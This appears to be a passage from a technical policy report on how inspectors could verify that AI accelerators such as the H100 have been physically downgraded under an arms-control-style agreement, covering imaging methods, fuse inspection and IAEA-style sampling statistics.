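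Counterfeit analysts have the same difficulty. I-Connect007 published a case in which suspect parts had visible defects that a routine treatment for parts in long storage could have caused. The analysts could not reject the parts on the defects alone, so they had to isolate subtle differences between the parts and authentic ones.

Curtiss-Wright's *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), a defence company's purchasing procedure, warns that its tests may not show whether a part is authentic without known authentic examples or help from the original manufacturer. Under AS6171, a single sign is enough if it is conclusive, such as a completely different die. Otherwise, according to the passage quoted in ERAI's *How To Spot A Counterfeit Part*, the analyst must judge all the observations together and consider whether an odd feature is just a quality problem in an authentic part.

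### Where a trusted reference could come from

Inspectors could choose reference units at random from the owner's stock and seal them before the owner modifies the rest. They would image these units, then watch the owner downgrade a few of them. Inspectors would then know how the accelerator looked before the change and what a proper downgrade looks like. But the owner might have altered the whole stock beforehand, perhaps by adding a hidden connection to every board. References from one production batch could also mislead inspectors about units from another.

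Buying some units elsewhere would help with the first problem, and sealing several units from each batch would help with the second. Imaging every unit before and after its downgrade would largely remove the problem of variation but take far more work.

The manufacturer's layout is another possible reference. Manufacturers' information helped in the GAO investigation, where one manufacturer confirmed that some parts had an impossible date code. However, a layout shows the intended design without the normal variation between finished units, and it may be out of date. The inspected state might also distrust a layout from a foreign company whose government is party to the dispute. Inspectors could check the layout against a few units they take apart.

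If neither source is available, inspectors could compare many sampled units with one another. AS6171 lets laboratories rely on consistency within a batch when they have no authentic part or data sheet. In 2012, SMT Corp. used this method to find different die revisions in parts sold as a single batch, a mix that a manufacturer called "very unusual".

Agreement shows only that the units are alike, though. If an owner had restored most of them in the same way, the violating units would look normal and the compliant ones would look odd. A mixture of legitimate batches could also make an honest owner look suspicious.

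Measurements could help separate these cases. Lilani and colleagues graph the strength of wire connections, and a group of weak wires stands apart from the rest. An inspector could plot the size of solder bumps in the same way and ask the owner to use production records to explain any separate groups.

### Where the comparison with counterfeiting fails

Counterfeiters want to make money, so they have little reason to improve a fake once the extra work costs more than it earns. The sellers GAO bought from supplied parts with scratches, mismatched colours and, in one case, a competitor's die. A state trying to keep prohibited computing power could spend far more on each unit. It could buy the same equipment the inspectors use, study the published tests and practise until its repairs passed. Visual inspection's success in 2012 is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work against a state.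 A state would still have to restore many accelerators to regain much computing power, and it could make a visible mistake on any of them.

The test also has a different purpose. Under AS6171, a part with no sign of alteration passes, but the same result on an accelerator declared as downgraded would be evidence of a violation. An unclear image could not count as a pass, because the inspector would not have confirmed the change.

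Reworked solder or a missing internal part would count against a chip in a counterfeit test but might be normal on a properly downgraded accelerator. For each kind of downgrade, inspectors would need a new list of which marks should be present and which would suggest a later repair.

The standard of proof would probably have to be higher too. PJLA says a laboratory can reach a verdict if it is reasonably confident that a part is more likely counterfeit than not. A buyer who is wrong may lose a shipment or a supplier, but a false accusation against a state could end the agreement. Governments would probably want to agree in advance on how to re-examine a flagged unit, with the owner present, before anyone alleged a violation.

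## Tests that would confirm a change to memory, links or compute

The marks an inspector should look for depend on the declared change. If an owner declares that memory is disconnected, broken solder joints support the declaration and intact ones contradict it. Changes to memory, links and compute require different tests, and other conditions can be mistaken for each of these changes. The physical evidence can also suggest how hard the change would be to undo.

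### Missing stacks and blank silicon

An empty memory position is the easiest change to confirm, either by eye with the cooler and lid off or with a coarse X-ray image.

A memory position can be filled by something other than memory. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains that the common H100 has seven pieces of silicon on its interposer: the compute die, five HBM stacks and a dummy die that supports the structure. The H100 NVL, a pair of connected cards, has six working stacks in each package. An X-ray outline would show six filled memory positions in both versions.

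Even close observers have been unsure what the sixth position contains. When NVIDIA launched the A100, the H100's predecessor, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* reported that the company would not say whether the sixth stack was absent, a dummy or disabled. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Kicks Off HBM3 Mass Production, Ships to Nvidia* later reported that the H100 has 96 GB of memory, with 80 GB available to users, which conflicts with the account by Patel and colleagues. The same article lists a 5,120-bit memory interface, which matches five stacks of 1,024 bits each. That width does not show what is in the sixth position, because a disabled stack would not increase it.

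A teardown can show whether a particular unit has been modified. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes an H100-family GPU from NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module and lists six 16 GB stacks inside it.

Without a teardown, the best way to tell stacked memory from a solid block of silicon is to look for metal inside it. The memory needs through-silicon vias (TSVs) in its dies and microbumps between them, and a solid block has neither. Eight tin microbumps in a vertical line, each 0.02 mm thick, would stop about 54% of a 60 keV X-ray beam, compared with about 6% for blank silicon.

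A single grid of dots in an X-ray image taken from above is not enough to confirm a memory stack. The patent *Package structures and methods of forming the same* describes a dummy die attached to the interposer beside the compute die and the memory. If solder holds such a die in place, the image could show a grid beneath it too. The inspector should look for microbumps at several heights, with TSVs between them.

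Genuine memory can also look blank from above. TrendForce reports that HBM packages have a dummy die on top of the memory dies to maintain the stack's height, protect it and help remove heat. An inspector who examined only this top die could mistake a working stack for a blank.

The opposite mistake could happen with the practice parts that packaging companies use. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package* (Jung, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a test package with two "mimic" memory stacks, which had test wiring but did not work as memory. Amkor built the package to check its design before risking expensive working parts. An inspector might not be able to tell a good mimic from real memory in an X-ray image. An agreement could avoid this problem by allowing only empty positions or plain silicon.

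The condition of the interposer would help show how hard it would be to add memory back. Torn pads would be hard to reuse, while clean pads would suggest that someone had prepared the position for another stack.

The type of solder matters for the same reason. SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suspected that Chinese companies were recovering HBM from packages designed to come apart, with weak, low-temperature solder. The resin in an H100 would make removal much harder, but inspectors could still check the solder's composition and ask the owner to hand over the removed stacks.

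### Memory that is present but disconnected

An owner could leave a memory stack in place and break its connections. Jung and colleagues report that a current HBM stack has roughly 4,000 connections. Of these, 1,024 carry data to and from the compute die, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Others carry power, timing signals and commands. Breaking a few essential connections could stop the whole stack from working, so a failed memory test would not show how thoroughly the owner had disconnected it.

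The right test depends on where the connections are broken. A high-resolution X-ray scan should show missing microbumps. It probably would not show cuts in the interposer wiring, since the University of Florida's scans of a P100 could not resolve those wires. To find such cuts, the inspector would have to cut open the package and polish down to the wiring, and would need to know which wires to look for.

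The inspector would also need a map of the microbumps, because some carry no signals. SemiAnalysis notes that SK Hynix can add dummy bumps to help remove heat. Removing these would disconnect nothing, but it could make an X-ray image look as if connections had been cut.

A defective joint can also conduct electricity. In a "head-in-pillow" defect, one solder ball rests in another without fully joining it. Semiconductor Engineering reports that such a joint typically passes electrical tests but may fail later under heat or mechanical stress. Joints like this in a supposedly disconnected stack might therefore still work.

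Ordinary damage can resemble a deliberate break. Jung and colleagues repeatedly cooled their test packages to −65°C and heated them to 125°C. Acoustic images then showed signs of cracks, and cross-sections confirmed them in the resin between the interposer and the stand-in for the compute die. A different resin and lid adhesive prevented the cracks.

Reconnecting memory would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a focused ion beam can cut a narrow hole in a chip and deposit platinum to make a new conducting path. Chip wiring is mostly copper, so platinum in the wrong place would be a strong sign of repair. A technician would first have to get past the stack or the silicon in the way, then make these repairs one at a time. An agreement could therefore make reversal much harder by requiring hundreds of breaks instead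 of a few.

### Memory capacity that is switched off

A stack can be intact and connected while part of its capacity is switched off. TechPowerUp found product identifiers for H100 versions with 64 GB and 94 GB of memory. Six 16 GB stacks would provide 96 GB, so the 94 GB figure suggests a version with all six stacks and about 2 GB unavailable. The 64 GB version could have four working stacks, or more than four with some capacity disabled, and the advertised capacity does not show which.

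An inspector can work out the installed capacity by counting the memory dies and identifying their type. The dies TechInsights found in the Grace Hopper GPU hold 16 gigabits (2 GB) each, so eight of them make a 16 GB stack. Yole Group found eight 1 GB dies in each stack of the A100. Five of these stacks give 40 GB, the capacity advertised for the first A100. If the installed capacity exceeds the declared capacity, a fuse or firmware must be disabling the difference, and the inspector has to confirm that separately.

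Counting memory stacks is not enough to confirm an accelerator's memory capacity, because stacks of similar size can hold different numbers of dies. TechInsights (2025) found eight memory dies in each stack of NVIDIA's B200, and its *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes stacks of twelve in a later product. Manufacturers can fit more dies into a limited height by making each one thinner. If an owner removed half of an accelerator's eight-die stacks and replaced the rest with twelve-die stacks using dies of the same capacity, the accelerator would lose only a quarter of its memory, provided it could use the new stacks.

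A vertical CT slice or a cross-section would show the number of layers, and a teardown would also show the markings that identify each die. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C8E1K6MX 2nd Gen. 8 Gb HBM2 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* combines X-ray images, die markings and cross-sections of memory from an A100. None of these methods would show which part of the capacity a setting had disabled.

### Links cut on a board or substrate

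A link's path depends on the version of the accelerator. Lenovo Press explains that NVLink, NVIDIA's link technology, runs through the server's circuit board in the module (SXM) version of the A800 accelerator, and through a small bridge between two cards in the plug-in version. Removing the bridge or altering the server board would break the links but leave the accelerators unchanged, so the owner could restore the links by fitting another bridge or moving the modules to another server.

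A lasting change has to be on the accelerator's own board, in its package or on its die. A missing connector is easy to see, but an inspector needs a reference unit to know that it was there originally. Solder left on the pads would suggest that someone had removed it. Removing the small capacitors that many high-speed connections pass through would also break those connections. A technician could replace either kind of part with ordinary soldering equipment.

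Cuts in the board's outer copper layers should be visible under a microscope. Cuts in the inner layers need X-ray imaging, and copper in other layers may hide them. A cut in the package substrate would probably be even harder to image without a teardown, but it would also be hard to repair. The substrate Jung and colleagues used had 16 layers and was 2 mm thick.

An electrical measurement could supplement the images. In time-domain reflectometry, an engineer sends a short pulse into a wire and times the echo from a break. The distance to the break is:

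d = vt/2

Here v is the speed of the pulse and t is the time until the echo returns. On a typical circuit board, v is about 150 mm per nanosecond, so a break 20 mm away would return an echo after about 0.27 nanoseconds. The measurement works with the accelerator switched off, so firmware could not affect it. An unused wire designed to end at the same place would give a similar echo, so the inspector would still need the board's layout.

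The size of a cut affects how easily someone could repair it. A knife cut leaves two copper ends close together, which a technician could bridge with solder or thin wire. Removing a centimetre of copper from each trace would make the repair slower, and crude replacement wires might not carry signals at full speed. Signs of repair would include fresh solder, flux residue, scraped coating and wires not found on the reference unit.

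### Links disabled on the die

Every link ends at a transceiver, the circuit on the die that sends and receives its signals. NVIDIA's annotated photograph of its NVSwitch chip, which routes data between accelerators, shows the transceivers as separate blocks along the top and bottom of the die. If an accelerator's transceivers are similarly distinct, an infrared photograph could show whether an owner had physically destroyed them, but not whether a setting had disabled them.

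Export products show how much link speed can change without any known structural change. After American rules restricted sales of the A100 to China, NVIDIA introduced the A800. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA reduced the link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, and NVIDIA's data sheet confirms the lower figure. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* lists three versions, covering plug-in cards and server modules.

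The available accounts do not fully explain how NVIDIA imposed this limit. According to ALLPCB, an electronics website, the A800 uses eight NVLink channels instead of the A100's twelve. At 50 GB/s per channel, that gives 400 GB/s instead of 600, which matches the published speeds. But fuses, firmware or missing wires could each leave four channels unused, and ALLPCB does not say which NVIDIA used.

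Even less is public about the H800, the equivalent version of the H100. Data Center Dynamics cites a report that NVIDIA cut the H800's link speed by about half, and adds that the company declined to disclose exactly how the two products differ.

An A800 could look the same as an A100 in every X-ray and infrared image. Unless the manufacturer explained how it limited the A800's link speed, an inspector would not know whether to examine the board, the fuses or the firmware. The model name would not be reliable evidence of the link speed either, because an owner can change a label and, if the limit is in firmware, perhaps the speed itself.

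### A different or damaged compute die

If an owner declares that an accelerator contains a smaller or weaker compute die than the original product, X-ray imaging can confirm the die's size and an infrared photograph can confirm its main blocks. Huang estimates that even for chips made on processes below 10 nm, infrared imaging could determine the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns. Newer accelerators may need more than one such check because some have several compute dies. The GPU in the B200 was NVIDIA's first with multiple processor dies in one package, according to Semiconductor Digest.

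The main source of confusion is that two products could use the same die with different numbers of processing blocks enabled, and they would look alike in infrared. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA H100 SXM5 80 GB* lists 16,896 cores, NVIDIA's name for small arithmetic units. The same die would have 18,432 if all its blocks were enabled.

A different compute die would be strong evidence of a lasting change, because swapping the die means rebuilding the package. The inspector would still have to confirm that the new die was weaker than the original.

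Physical damage to selected blocks should also be hard to undo, because nobody is likely to rebuild millions of ruined transistors on a finished die. But burn marks on the back of the silicon may not reach the circuits on the far side, so the camera has to focus through the silicon on the circuits themselves. If the damaged surface scatters too much light, a technician could polish it or take a unit apart.

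The declaration should cover every block on the die, including those already disabled. If an owner destroyed 66 of an H100's 132 enabled blocks, the 12 disabled ones would remain. Some may be defective, but others might work if the owner found a way to switch them on.

### What programmed fuses look like

Programming a fuse normally breaks or weakens a conducting path, while programming an antifuse makes an insulator conduct. Both changes are permanent. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main types and the methods that can reveal whether each is programmed.

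| Type | What programming does | What can show the change |
|---|---|---|
| Laser fuse | A laser cuts a metal strip in the top wiring layer | Ordinary microscope |
| Metal fuse | Current melts a thin piece of metal | Electron microscope, or an ordinary microscope on some older chips |
| Silicide fuse | Current displaces a metal-rich layer on a silicon strip | Electron microscope |
| Metal-to-metal antifuse | Voltage breaks down an insulator between wiring layers | Electron microscope image of a cross-section, on older chips |
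| Amorphous-silicon antifuse | Voltage creates a conducting filament in the silicon | Electron microscope image of a cross-section |
| Gate-oxide antifuse | Voltage breaks down a very thin insulator in a transistor | Transmission electron microscope, or voltage contrast |

Except for laser fuses, most types of fuse can only be inspected by removing layers of the chip or cutting through it. Rahman and colleagues reproduce images of a metal or silicide fuse before and after programming, from a Qualcomm modem chip made at the 20 nm node. The break is visible under an electron microscope. If an accelerator used this type, an inspector could probably confirm during a teardown whether the fuse had been programmed.

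Gate-oxide antifuses are common in modern chips and much harder to read. Their insulator can be about 1 nm thick, too thin for an ordinary scanning electron microscope to show the damage. A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the sample, can show it. One laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly over $3,000 per specimen, and each specimen might contain one bit or a few neighbouring bits. If each of the 144 blocks on an H100 had its own bit and each bit needed its own specimen, reading them all would cost about $430,000.

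Zonenberg and colleagues read antifuses faster with voltage contrast, which makes electrical differences visible. They exposed the contacts above the antifuses in a 40 nm microcontroller and scanned them with an ion beam, which left charge on the surface. Charge leaked away through programmed antifuses, so their contacts appeared bright, while the contacts of unprogrammed antifuses held their charge and appeared dark. After about a day of preparation, the researchers read a block of 4,096 bits in roughly an hour.

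Raspberry Pi, which makes the microcontroller, confirmed the result and described the process as painstaking and expensive. The method read the bits in pairs, because two neighbouring antifuses shared each contact. A bright contact meant that at least one of the two was programmed, but did not show which. An inspector who knew that one bit in a pair was blank could tell whether the other was programmed.

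Preparing the chip can also create false evidence. When Zonenberg and colleagues tried cleaning one sample with argon ions, every antifuse in the array became programmed. If programming an antifuse disables a block, an inspector who made this mistake would find every block disabled and wrongly conclude that the owner had complied. Applying the same preparation to a reference unit with a known mixture of programmed and blank antifuses should expose the problem.

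The inspector must also know what each bit controls. Zonenberg and colleagues worked out the layout of their chip's memory in about three days by programming known patterns into two test devices. For an accelerator, the manufacturer would probably have to provide a map. None of these studies read an accelerator's fuses or identified the type of fuse an H100 uses.

### Checking a disabled block while the chip runs

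Optical probing might show whether a block is active without destroying the unit. In this technique, which Rahman and colleagues describe, infrared laser light passes through the back of a running chip and reflects off its circuits. Electrical activity slightly changes the reflected light, so an instrument can map the areas that switch at a chosen frequency. Optical probing suits the H100's compute die, as infrared photography does. Researchers have used it to read values stored in small circuits called registers.

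An inspector could use the same technique to look for activity in a block that should be disabled, though this would be a new application. It would show only how the block behaved during the test, so a block that firmware had left idle would look the same as one that a fuse had disabled.

Programmed fuses are hard to reverse, but an owner may be able to turn a disabled block back on without reversing them. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks on the same type of microcontroller that Zonenberg and colleagues studied. The researchers could turn disabled processor cores back on by disturbing the chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or laser light. Accelerators have different protections, so the result may not apply to them, but it shows that a correct fuse setting does not prove that a block will stay off. Inspectors would also need to ask the manufacturer whether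 programming additional fuses could override the first setting.

A limit set in firmware leaves no structural trace. If the firmware sits in a separate memory chip on the board, an inspector could read its contents and compare them with an approved copy. The comparison would confirm only what the chip held on the day of the inspection.

### A worked case: half the memory and all the links

Suppose a state declares a batch of H100 NVL accelerators, each with half its memory stacks removed and all its links cut. Each package originally had six 16 GB stacks, so three should remain, with a total capacity of 48 GB. This example uses the NVL because the common 80 GB H100 has five working stacks, which cannot be halved exactly.

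The declaration should give the positions of the removed stacks, the material that now fills them, the number of memory dies in each remaining stack and the location of every cut. In this example, the owner has filled the three positions with blank silicon and removed 10 mm of copper from every link trace, starting 20 mm from the card's edge contacts. The owner left the contacts in place for testing.

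Before the inspection, the parties prepare reference units in both the original and downgraded states. Published measurements could help them check these references. For example, TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array* is a commercial analysis of the H100 package's structure, materials and dimensions.

The inspector first records the serial number, removes the cooler and any lid, and photographs both sides of the board. Fresh solder, added wires or disturbed coating near the cuts would need an explanation. A coarse X-ray image of the package should then show dense metal in three memory positions and much less in the others. Dense metal in four or more positions would contradict the declaration.

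Next, the inspector makes one finer X-ray scan in each of the six positions. At the speed Yun reported for an intact die, each scan would cover about 42 square millimetres in 12 minutes, so all six would take 72 minutes, not counting set-up. A complete package might need longer exposures. Each scan would cover about 38% of a position measuring 10 by 11 mm, the size of the memory stand-ins Jung and colleagues used.

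The three remaining stacks should have TSVs and several layers of microbumps, while the blank positions should have no TSVs and at most one layer of solder. The inspector also counts the memory dies in each remaining stack. Eight would fit the declaration, while twelve would mean that the owner had fitted stacks with more capacity. If the image of a blank position is unclear, the inspector can check it separately with acoustic microscopy.

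For the links, the inspector takes an X-ray image of the cut area and sends a pulse into each trace from its contact. Every trace should return an echo after about 0.27 nanoseconds. A pulse that travelled farther would suggest a missed cut or a repair. An echo at the right time would not rule out a wire attached on the far side of the gap, so the inspector also compares the traces there with those on the reference unit.

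A die may have more links than its card uses, and the declaration should also show where the unused ones end. The accelerator needs the card's ordinary connection to its server to remain useful. Accelerators could still exchange data through that connection, although more slowly, so cutting every link would not isolate them completely.

The inspector then switches the accelerator on and runs a performance test, which should show no more than 48 GB of memory and no working links. Test results that match the images would be stronger evidence than either the test or the images alone.

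Finally, the inspector takes one or more units apart. A cross-section through a remaining stack should confirm the number of dies, and another through a blank position should show solid silicon. A third through the cut area should show that no inner layer carries a path around the gap. If the scan found TSVs in a position declared blank, the teardown could show whether the part there is working memory or a mimic.

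A unit that passed all these tests would very probably match the declaration at the time of inspection. The owner would find the memory change hard to undo, but a skilled technician might restore the links by bridging the gaps in the traces. To make the link cuts last, the parties could require cuts inside the package substrate or physical destruction of the transceivers, though either would be harder to inspect.

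### Matching alterations to tests

In the table, "shown" means published work has imaged the deciding feature on some chip or package, though not necessarily on a downgraded accelerator. "Inferred" means the test should work, based on its physics or results on similar parts. "Not visible" means the feature can't be seen at resolutions practical for a whole package. The visual-check column assumes the cooler and lid are off.

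| Alteration | Visual check | X-ray or CT | Acoustic microscopy | Infrared | Teardown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stack missing | Inferred | Shown | Inferred | Inferred | Shown |
| Memory replaced by blank silicon | Not visible | Shown | Inferred | Inferred | Shown |
| Memory disconnected at the microbumps | Not visible | Shown | Inferred | Not visible | Shown |
| Memory disconnected in the interposer wiring | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Inferred |
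| Link connector or board component removed | Inferred | Inferred | Not visible | Not visible | Inferred |
| Link trace cut in the board or substrate | Inferred, outer board layers only | Inferred | Not visible | Not visible | Inferred |
| Different compute die | Inferred, size only | Shown, size only | Inferred, size only | Shown | Shown |
| Compute blocks or link transceivers physically destroyed | Not visible | Not visible | Inferred, if the silicon cracked | Inferred | Inferred |
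| Memory, links or compute disabled by fuses | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Shown, on other chips |
| Memory, links or compute limited by firmware | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

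## How many chips an inspector must examine

How many randomly chosen chips inspectors must examine depends mainly on the violation threshold, the smallest number of violating chips they must be able to detect. If an owner has 100,000 chips and 1,000 are in violation, examining about 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one violating chip. If only 16 are in violation, inspectors must examine about 17,100 for the same chance.

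### The chance of missing every violating unit

Suppose a stock of N accelerators contains r violating units, and an inspector draws n units at random. Assume for now that the test never makes a mistake. The first draw misses with probability (N − r)/N. That unit then leaves the pool, so the second draw misses with probability (N − r − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these terms gives the hypergeometric formula:

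P(miss) = C(N − r, n)/C(N, n)

If 2 of 10 units are violating and the inspector draws 3 at random, the chance of missing both is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or about 47%, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The detection probability is therefore about 53%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has used a simpler version for decades. Each violating unit has a probability of about n/N of being in the sample, so all r of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. If β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors accept, the sample size is:

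n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

In a safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) explains that this formula errs toward a larger sample. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method reduces the sample by at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

The table applies both methods to 100,000 accelerators at a 95% detection probability, so β is 0.05. The last column uses the rule of thumb 3N/r, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule overstates the required sample size when the sample is a large part of the stock. The multiplier is 2.3 for 90% detection and 4.6 for 99%.

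| Violating units | IAEA formula | Exact method | 3N/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 298 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 | 2,950 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 17,075 | 17,074 | 18,750 |

Food inspectors use a similar calculation. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of items in violation and n is the number of samples. If 1% of items are in violation, 299 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

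Even below the threshold, an inspector who samples 300 units would catch an owner with 500 violating units 78% of the time and an owner with 100 about 26% of the time. The American military standard for destructive analysis caps its sample at 30 units. If 1,000 of 100,000 units were violating, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time.

A 95% detection probability means that an owner with r violating units would fail the inspection 95% of the time. It is not the probability that an owner who passes has complied, which also depends on how likely the inspector thought a violation was beforehand. If the inspector had put the chance of a violation of this size at 10%, with full compliance as the only alternative, a clean sample would lower it to about 0.6%.

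### Setting the violation threshold

One option is to set the threshold as a percentage of the stock, as Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, does when it checks its inventory. For its most sensitive material, the sample must have a 95% chance of revealing a problem if 3% of the items are defective. Wendelberger calculates in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* that this takes 99 samples whether the inventory has 15,000 items or ten million.

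A detection threshold set as a percentage of the stock lets the owner of a larger stock hide more chips. For example, 3% of ten million accelerators is 300,000, enough for a very large AI data centre.

The IAEA starts from a fixed quantity instead, such as 8 kg of plutonium, roughly what a bomb might need. In one example from its manual, inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg of uranium from a store of 12,000 items holding 20 kg each. A diverter would have to empty 75 items, so sampling 470 gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss. With a fixed quantity, a stock ten times larger needs a sample about ten times larger.

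For accelerators, the equivalent is the computing capacity that would defeat the agreement's purpose, divided by the capacity each violating unit adds. Suppose the agreement is meant to prevent secret training runs of 10²⁵ operations within a year. At its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 performs about 3.2 × 10²² operations a year, so the run would require 318 H100s. Inspectors would need to sample about 940 chips from a stock of 100,000.

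This assumes that the accelerators run at full speed all year, which real training does not achieve. If they ran at 40% of their rated speed, the owner would need about 790 of them and inspectors would need only about 380 samples, so assuming full speed is the cautious choice.

If downgraded accelerators keep half their speed, restoring one adds only half an accelerator's worth of capacity, so an owner would have to restore twice as many. But the owner might combine these with computing power it holds legally, and would then need fewer. The capacity added by restored links is harder to estimate, because a link is useful only if the accelerator at the other end has a restored link too.

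Newer chips also require a larger sample, because fewer of them are needed to reach a given threshold of computing power. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, report that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, or 2.5 H100s each. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would therefore equal 400 of these TPUs, and the sample from a stock of 100,000 would rise from 300 to about 750.

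### Published estimates and current stocks

Shavit gives a formula for a related problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* In that proposal, accelerators save snapshots of the AI model they are training at random times, and inspectors look for snapshots from a prohibited run. With N and β as above, the number of accelerators to inspect in each period is:

n ≥ [ln β/ln(1 − (H/(aTN))(1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

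H is the number of operations in the training run, a is the number one accelerator performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run therefore needs H/(aT) accelerators, which corresponds to r. Tₘ is the length of the inspection period, and f is the number of snapshots per day. The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the probability that an accelerator used in the run saved any evidence of it. The last factor, Tₘ/T, reduces the sample because a long run spans several rounds of inspection.

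The table gives some of Shavit's results. They assume H100s at full speed, one snapshot every ten days on average, and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. The first two rows are real language models, and the others are projections for larger versions of a model called Chinchilla.

| Training run | Operations | H100s to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
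|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Not applicable | 58 |

Shavit estimates that in a world with ten million accelerators, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run the size of Chinchilla-280B would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, a pace too fast for detailed scans, the work would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

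Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses a simpler formula:

n = F × ln β/ln(1 − M/N)

Baker assumes one inspection round a year, a 90% detection probability and a serious violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators for a year. In a world with 2.5 billion accelerators, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in facility inventories, as well as 25,000 seals.

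Baker deliberately chose a high figure, 2.5 billion, which is still far above the actual stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold by January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a later Epoch AI estimate that more than 60 large sites represent 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a total of about 44 million, but the true figure may be lower because some of those sites were still under construction.

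With 44 million accelerators, Baker's formula gives only about 1,000 to 10,000 examinations a year. A stricter standard, with a threshold of 1,000 H100s and a 95% chance of detection, would require about 132,000. If the threshold stays fixed, these numbers will rise as total computing power grows. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

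### When the test misses violating units

A test with sensitivity s finds a violating unit only if the inspector draws it and the test then flags it. The probability of both is about sn/N, which changes the sample size to:

n = (N/s)(1 − β^(1/r))

If 1,000 of 100,000 units are in violation, an inspector must examine about 300 units with a perfectly sensitive test and about 600 with a test that has 50% sensitivity. At 95% sensitivity, which a blind trial with 59 restored units could demonstrate, the required sample is only 315.

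A larger sample cannot always make up for a weak test. If a stock has four violating units and the test has a 50% chance of catching each one, an inspector who examines the whole stock would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. A sensitivity of one half might mean that the test misses a random half of the violating units, perhaps because of noise in the images. It might instead mean that owners have two ways to cheat and the test detects only one. An owner who used the other method on every violating unit would never be caught, however many units the inspector examined, so the inspector would need a different test.

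### Combining cheap and expensive tests

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because someone diverting material can take a lot from a few items or a little from many. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021), the IAEA calculates detection probability across this whole range. Large losses are easy to see but affect few items. A diverter who takes only a little from each item has to take from many, so a small sample is likely to include an affected item, although the loss is hard to see.

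*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) uses this trade-off to design an inspection of used reactor fuel stored under water. Its main example is a pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. The inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg of plutonium. They have three instruments and use only one on each assembly they select. Two observe the faint light that used fuel produces in water, and the third maps the fuel's gamma radiation.

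| Instrument | Smallest loss it detects | Time per assembly | Assemblies examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | All 96 pins | 3 seconds | 172 |
| Digital light viewer | 30% of the pins | 1 minute | 543 |
| Gamma tomography | 1 pin | 7 minutes | 379 |

The plan starts with the losses that are hardest to detect. To avoid detection by either light viewer, a diverter could take at most 28 pins from each assembly, and would need to take them from 14 assemblies to collect 8 kg. With r = 14, the sampling formula gives 380 tomography measurements, and the exact calculation gives 379.

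A diverter willing to risk detection by the digital viewer could take up to 95 pins from each assembly and would then need only five assemblies. Finding one of those five takes 922 measurements. Tomography would also detect these losses, so the 379 assemblies already chosen for it leave 543 for the digital viewer. A diverter could also empty four assemblies completely. Finding one of those four takes 1,094 measurements. The other two methods already cover 922, which leaves 172 for the simple viewer.

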